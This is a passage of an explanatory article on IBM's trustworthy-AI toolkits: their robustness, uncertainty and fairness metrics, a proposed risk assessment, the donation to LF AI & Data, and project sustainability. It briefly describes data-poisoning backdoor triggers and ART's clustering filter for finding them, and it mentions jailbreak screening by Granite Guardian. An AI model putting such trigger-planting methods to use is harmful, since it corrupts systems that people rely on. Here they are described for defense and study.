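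A neural network has no such simple formula, because its sensitivity varies from one input to the next. Nicolae and colleagues define empirical robustness, one of ART's metrics, as the average size of the successful changes made by a chosen attack. It doesn't show how often the attack failed, and a better attack might succeed with smaller changes.

Another metric, CLEVER, samples points around an input to estimate how steeply the model's scores can change there, so it doesn't depend on a particular attack. It divides the chosen class's lead over a rival class by that steepness, just as the example divided 0.5 by 3. The result estimates a size below which no change to the input can flip the decision. It is not a guarantee, because sampling can miss a spot where the scores change faster.

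Adversarial training is one way to make a model more robust. The software uses an attack to alter training examples, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on a mixture of original and altered examples. In the loan example, it might add the point (0.8, 1.2) with the label "approve", which would push the model's boundary away from the applicant. ART replaces half of the examples in each training batch by default and can rotate through several attacks. The model is trained only against the attacks the developer selected, so others may still work.

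Poisoning needs a different defense because the attacker has already altered the training data. Nicolae and colleagues describe a street-sign model that works normally until someone puts a special sticker on a stop sign, which the model then classifies as a speed limit sign. One of ART's filters looks for such triggers by grouping training examples by the activity they produce inside the network. In a set of handwritten digits, examples labeled "five" split into two groups, one of genuine fives and one of fours with a small dot in the corner. The method always produces two clusters, even in clean data, so the filter needs further analysis to decide whether either is poisoned.

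The categories in ART are close to those in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency that covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. NIST also warns that AI systems "remain vulnerable to attacks" despite the field's progress.

### UQ360: knowing when a model might be wrong

A model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, especially for cases unlike those in its training data. UQ360 estimates how much to trust each prediction. Two of its makers, Prasanna Sattigeri and Q. Vera Liao, said that explanations show how AI works, whereas uncertainty estimates expose "limits and potential failure points", according to insideHPC's *IBM Releases AI Toolkit for Deep Learning Uncertainties* (2021). Ghosh and colleagues write that the estimates can also suggest remedies, such as more data when uncertainty in the model is high, or a better way of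 representing the data when uncertainty in the data is high.

UQ360 divides its methods into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic methods use models that produce uncertainty estimates along with their predictions. In quantile regression, for example, a model can predict one value that only 2.5% of outcomes should fall below and another that only 2.5% should exceed, which gives a 95% interval. Extrinsic methods add uncertainty estimates to a model that lacks them. For example, a second model, or meta-model, can learn where the original tends to err. Extrinsic methods suit a company that can't rebuild its model.

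Uncertainty estimates can be wrong, so UQ360 also measures their calibration, or how well stated confidence matches results. If a model gives each of 100 borrowers an 80% chance of repaying, about 80 should repay. Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 80% of all borrowers repay, a model that gives everyone an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish good risks from bad ones.

For predictions of numbers, the toolkit measures prediction interval coverage probability (PICP), the share of true values that fall inside their intervals, and mean prediction interval width (MPIW). Suppose a bank predicts ten customers' card spending next month, with intervals meant to contain 95% of true values. If only seven of the ten values fall inside, PICP is 0.7. Ten cases is a small sample, but intervals with true 95% coverage would contain seven or fewer of the ten values only about 1% of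 the time. The bank could perhaps capture all ten values by widening the intervals from an average of $400 to $2,000 (a higher MPIW), but the predictions would be much less useful.

Coverage and width therefore need to be considered together. A code example in the UQ360 paper chooses between models by coverage alone, which favors wide intervals. Researchers now commonly compare widths at a fixed level of coverage. *CLEAR* (2025), for example, reports intervals on average 28.2% and 17.4% narrower than those of two baseline methods across 17 datasets, while keeping coverage at the intended level. It also calls producing valid prediction intervals an open problem.

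The best outside assessment of UQ360 is *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (2022), by Pintz, Sicking and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They searched 180 code repositories and found eleven toolkits that met their criteria. UQ360 had the widest range of methods, and they praised its guidance on choosing a method and communicating the results. But it was less flexible than its two closest rivals. It typically required data in tables, and changing a model's design or training often meant editing the toolkit's code.

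### Using the measurements to assess risk

Hind, David Piorkowski and John Richards cover the subjects of all four toolkits in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*. They consider an organization that has bought or inherited a finished model and can't find out how its developers built it. They propose an assessment like a home inspection, in which an expert tests the model as it stands and reports on its risks.

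The paper covers five kinds of risk and cites an IBM toolkit for each: UQ360 for performance and uncertainty, AIF360 for fairness, ART for attacks, AIX360 for explainability, and AI Privacy 360 for privacy. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards want measurements of these risks to supplement reviews of how developers built a model. They compare this to a doctor ordering blood tests and also asking how the patient feels.

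They name several obstacles:

- **Choosing a metric:** A single risk can have dozens of competing metrics, as fairness does, and assessors need help to pick one and understand the result.
- **Setting a threshold:** An acceptable value often depends on the use, as a safe driving speed depends on the road. New York City's law on AI in hiring requires a bias audit but specifies no passing score.
- **Combining results:** An overall score is convenient but can hide a serious weakness, and readers tend to ignore its caveats, as they do the margin of error in political polls.
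- **Comparing models:** A standard set of tests makes comparison possible, but different models need different tests. Fairness to people is irrelevant to a model that finds manufacturing defects.
- **Getting access:** An assessor must at least be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs, which may expose private or proprietary information.

The paper is a proposal and doesn't try out an assessment on a real model. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards conclude that suitable metrics are now available and that the next step is to use them. They are more cautious about explainability, saying the field still needs ways to assess how explainable a model is, especially to the people who receive the explanations. AIX360 can generate an explanation for a refused applicant, but an assessor would still have no accepted way to score the model on explainability. Model owners could avoid the access problem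 by running the tests themselves, but the three researchers expect that owners might need considerable training to do so effectively.

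## The donation to Linux Foundation AI and what followed

In 2020 IBM donated AIF360, ART and AIX360 to LF AI (now LF AI & Data), the Linux Foundation's branch for open-source AI projects. The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit consortium that began with the Linux operating system and now supports software from many companies. Anyone could already use and change the three toolkits for free, so the donation mainly affected who would manage them.

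### The transfer

IBM laid the groundwork for the donation in 2019, when it joined LF AI and helped set up a Trusted AI Committee there. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, the IBM executives who announced the donation, wrote that the committee had grown to more than ten organizations. Its members included AT&T, Tencent and Huawei's Futurewei, according to AI Business' *Three projects move under the wing of the open source organization*. They worked on principles for trustworthy AI and on connecting the toolkits to Kubeflow Pipelines and Apache NiFi, which automate machine-learning and data workflows.

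On June 18, 2020, LF AI's technical committee voted to host the toolkits. The news became public on June 29, when SiliconANGLE (2020) reported it. The foundation and IBM still had to settle each project's charter and governance. On September 22, the foundation announced in *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (LF AI & Data, 2020) that all three had formally joined, with new logos, websites and GitHub addresses.

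Other pages from the foundation give different dates for the move. LF AI & Data later wrote that ART joined in June 2020, while AIF360's project page at LF AI gives July. The dates probably refer to different steps in the process.

UQ360 was not part of the donation because IBM didn't release it until 2021. IBM doesn't seem to have donated it later either. The Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data*, a list of the foundation's projects as of March 2026, includes the other three toolkits but not UQ360.

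### What IBM gave up and what it kept

TechTarget's *IBM donates AI ethics tools to Linux Foundation* explained that a company running an open-source project can decide who works on it, what direction it takes and how fast it changes. A bank might hesitate to build on such a project because the company's priorities could change. IBM gave up that control under the foundation's model, which favors no single vendor. Animesh Singh, an IBM architect, told TechTarget that the toolkits would be in a neutral space "with no IP or trademark concerns" for users.

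IBM's other stated reason was to let a larger community develop the toolkits together. Singh also said IBM had already planned the move and that "recent events across the globe" had confirmed it was right, but didn't name the events. IBM had announced weeks earlier that it would stop developing general-purpose facial recognition. The company may also have had a commercial motive, since it sells products for managing AI and benefits if its methods become common practice. Its executives didn't give this as a reason.

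IBM kept one of those products, Watson OpenScale, so it could still sell software based on the same research after the donation. The company had built its bias detection and mitigation algorithms into OpenScale, and Moore and colleagues wrote that this made IBM the first vendor to address AI bias in a real product.

IBM's staff also kept doing much of the work. ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a page of statistics compiled in 2025, counts 358 commits to AIF360. A commit is a saved set of changes, from a corrected typo to a new algorithm. Samuel Hoffman of IBM, who co-wrote the AIF360 paper, made 160 commits, about 45% of the total. The project's website still had an IBM address. Beat Buesser of IBM Research was leading ART when it graduated to the foundation's higher level.

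Hind's name appears on 19 AIF360 commits, under two email addresses, which shows that he worked on the repository as well as the paper. The count does not show what he changed or whether he did so before or after the donation.

Hind's one documented contribution to LF AI's own activities is an interview about AIX360 and FactSheets. It appeared in the third episode of a seven-episode video series about trusted AI that Anessa Petteruti, a computer science student at Brown University, made with the foundation. Mathieu Sinn presented ART in another episode. Hind didn't sign IBM's announcement, and available records don't show him having a role in the foundation's governance.

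### ART graduates

LF AI sorts its projects by maturity. Sandbox is for early projects, Incubation for those gaining users and contributors, and Graduate for established ones. A Graduate project gets extra support and becomes eligible for a voting seat on the technical committee, which has a say in how the foundation treats other projects.

ART is the only one of the three to have graduated. LF AI & Data cited ART's wide adoption, contributions from several organizations, documented governance, and a badge for good security practice from the Open Source Security Foundation. The project had 343 contributors and more than 2,800 stars on GitHub.

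The graduation probably happened later than December 2021, the date given in the announcement. According to its agenda, the technical committee at LF AI & Data was due to review the graduation proposal on January 13, 2022, and a later study of robustness tools, discussed below, dates the graduation to February 2022. December may be when the foundation collected its statistics.

Microsoft's support is better evidence of ART's reach than its number of stars. Hyrum Anderson, a Microsoft engineer, wrote for the announcement that Counterfit, the company's open-source tool for testing the security of AI systems, "builds on the strong foundation" of frameworks like ART. Singh listed more than a dozen organizations whose staff contributed to ART or used it, including Intel, General Motors and the US defense research agency DARPA. He didn't separate contributors from users, so the list doesn't show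 how many outsiders wrote code.

AIF360 and AIX360 were still at the Incubation level in July 2024, according to LF AI & Data. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation counted 710 contributors to ART, 389 to AIF360 and 139 to AIX360. These counts evidently include people who contributed something other than code, since ecosyste.ms counted only 72 people with commits to AIF360.

The foundation's role in ART's success is unclear. ART had other advantages, including a DARPA grant that IBM's researchers won in 2019 for work on attacks against AI. Its developers also have a steady supply of work, because researchers keep inventing attacks that a testing library has to add.

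AIF360 had the same host, but its releases slowed. piwheels' *aif360* lists seven full releases in the 21 months before the 2020 vote and only four afterwards, the last in April 2024. The slowdown could be normal for a project whose main parts are finished, but it shows that moving to a foundation was not enough to speed up development.

In May 2025, AIwire's *Linux Foundation Expands AI Tooling with 3 IBM-Backed Open Source Projects* (2025) reported that LF AI & Data had accepted three later donations from IBM, namely Docling, Data Prep Kit and BeeAI. By March 2026, Docling, which extracts usable content from documents, had 2,620 contributors, more than twice as many as ART, AIF360 and AIX360 combined. Data Prep Kit had 138. IBM donated both projects to the same foundation at the same time, so demand for the software probably explains much of the difference.

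### The toolkits today

| Toolkit | Level at LF AI & Data | Latest release found | Signs of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Graduate | 1.20.1 (July 2025) | Commits in the second half of 2025 |
| AIF360 | Incubation in July 2024 | 0.6.1 (April 2024) | Two commits in a year, then new activity in late 2025 and June 2026 |
| AIX360 | Incubation in July 2024 | 0.3.0 | New code in early 2025 |
| UQ360 | Not a foundation project | 0.2 | None found after version 0.2 |

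ART's developers have kept adding features and removing outdated ones. Version 1.20.0 added support for newer object-detection models and dropped support for two old machine-learning frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. The Linux Foundation classes the project as active but rates its health only "Fair", a score lowered by the pace of development. Three active maintainers can merge changes, and the median response takes 30 days.

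ART also has a serious security flaw. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a vulnerability, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in all versions up to 1.20.1. Part of ART's Kubeflow component loads model files without restricting their contents, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the computer of whoever is testing the model. People who don't use that component may not be exposed, but anyone evaluating models from strangers should check for the flaw.

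AIX360 has grown considerably since its launch. Trusted-AI's *Releases* lists version 0.3.0 as adding methods for time series, such as sensor readings, and a method that produces rules describing when two models will disagree. TED, the method Hind led, is still in the package.

But AIX360's methods no longer all run in one Python installation. PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* specifies Python 3.10 for most of them, including TED and ProtoDash, and Python 3.6 for CEM and ProfWeight. A bank that wanted ProtoDash for its loan officers and CEM for its refused applicants would need two installations, one of them on Python 3.6, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2021. This weakens the toolkit's original appeal, which was that one package could give different people different explanations.

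UQ360 is in the worst condition. Its page on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, lists three releases and gives Python 3.7 as the only supported version. Python's developers stopped supporting that version in 2023. The instructions for copying the code direct users to an IBM server that outsiders can't use, although anyone can still install the packaged version.

### How long do such projects last?

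Most open-source tools for fairness and robustness become inactive within a few years. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) studied 61 fairness tools on GitHub. They searched for tools using terms taken from ones they already knew. To judge whether each tool was still maintained, they trained a model on 1,003 repositories of known status, using measures such as commits, contributors and closed issues over the previous 24 months.

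The model classed 32.2% of the fairness tools as active and 62.7% as inactive. The owners of the other 5.1% had archived them, which makes a repository read-only. Mim and colleagues also report that 53% of projects became inactive within three years. Their abstract mentions 50 projects, while the percentages fit a total of 59, but small corrections wouldn't change the overall result.

AIF360 stands out in their data for its popularity. Other GitHub users had made 838 copies, or "forks", of it, about twice as many as of Microsoft's Fairlearn, and 91 people had signed up for updates. The paper doesn't say whether the model classed AIF360 as active. The fork count isn't enough to tell, because the number of forks did not differ significantly between active and inactive projects (p = 0.08). The two groups did differ significantly in the number of contributors (p = 0.0005) and in the number of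 merged code proposals.

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, adapted this approach to robustness. They started with 11 known tools, screened 334 other candidates and ended up with 28. They used a simpler test, counting a project as active if someone had committed to its main branch in the 180 days before January 21, 2026.

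Five of the 28 passed, including ART. Another 22 were inactive, including Counterfit, and one was archived. CleverHans, a library for the same kind of testing as ART, had the most stars, 6,402 to ART's 5,784, but was inactive too.

The team also estimated how long projects stay active. They couldn't average the lifespans because the five active projects hadn't ended, so they used a Kaplan-Meier estimate, a method common in medical research. It counts such a project as surviving up to the last day of observation, without assuming anything about what happens next. The median time from first commit to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years, and the estimated chance of still being active after five years was 30%. Elsewhere, the paper gives a median of 2.89 years. This figure is almost exactly 180 days shorter, probably because it stops at a project's last commit and leaves out the waiting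 period that follows.

ART, which dates from 2017, had lasted far longer than the median tool in the study and had by far the most commits (13,057). It gained 837 stars in 2025, up from 614 in 2019, while CleverHans's annual gain fell from 972 to 221. But ART's developers took an average of 173 days to resolve an issue, and contributors proposed fewer changes than before. By the time of the study, 296 of the proposals submitted in 2021 had been closed, compared with 60 of those from 2024.

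### Quiet is not the same as broken

Owotogbe and colleagues warn against treating inactive tools as unusable, because a library can go without commits when it is finished as well as when nobody cares about it. Much of AIF360 consists of formulas that don't change, such as dividing one group's approval rate by another's.

People were still installing AIF360 when its development had almost stopped. ecosyste.ms recorded two commits in a year and about 21,600 downloads in one month of 2025. ART, which had undergone far more development, had about 27,700 downloads in 30 days in mid-2026, according to pepy.tech, though neither figure is a count of users.

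The result of the 180-day test also depends on when it is applied. The tracking site opentrain.ai recorded new code in AIF360 on June 8, 2026, and none in ART since December 12, 2025. If those records are complete and the AIF360 code went into the main branch, AIF360 would have counted as active in mid-June and ART as inactive, even though ART had been the busier project for years.

Still, unchanged software can stop working when the software around it changes. NumPy, the library that most scientific Python code uses for arithmetic, removed a name that AIF360's code used. AIF360's formulas were still correct, but the affected code would fail with newer versions of NumPy. Version 0.6.1 of AIF360 fixed this, according to SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes*. Without a maintainer, each user would have had to find and fix the problem.

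Anyone choosing one of the toolkits should therefore check whether it runs with their versions of Python and other libraries, which matters more than the date of the last commit. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend recording the toolkit's exact version, settings and dependencies for every assessment. Otherwise an auditor who repeats a test two years later may get a different result and be unable to tell whether the model or the toolkit changed.

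### Hind's work on language models

IBM's original four toolkits mostly suit models that sort cases or predict numbers. Hind has also worked on tools for language models, though he did not co-write the paper on ICX360, the later toolkit for such models. He is one of many co-authors of the 2024 paper on Granite Guardian, a family of openly available IBM models that check another model's inputs and outputs. They look for risks such as violent content, social bias and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. They can also check whether an answer is supported by the documents it is meant to draw on. A bank could use Granite Guardian to screen a chatbot's replies before customers see them.

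AIF360 compares outcomes for groups across many decisions, while Granite Guardian judges a particular prompt or reply. Granite Guardian might catch an insulting reply, but it could easily miss a chatbot that politely steers women toward smaller loans, because each conversation would look harmless by itself. It is also a trained model that makes mistakes, whereas anyone can check by hand the approval rates that AIF360 calculates.

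In 2025, Hind and his colleagues described the AI Risk Atlas, a catalog of AI risks. Its accompanying open-source software, Risk Atlas Nexus, links those risks to the categories in other organizations' frameworks and to relevant tests and countermeasures. A company can use it to work out which risks apply to a planned system before deciding what to measure. This helps with choosing among metrics, a problem Piorkowski, Hind and Richards had raised in 2022. Someone still has to run the tests and decide what results are acceptable.
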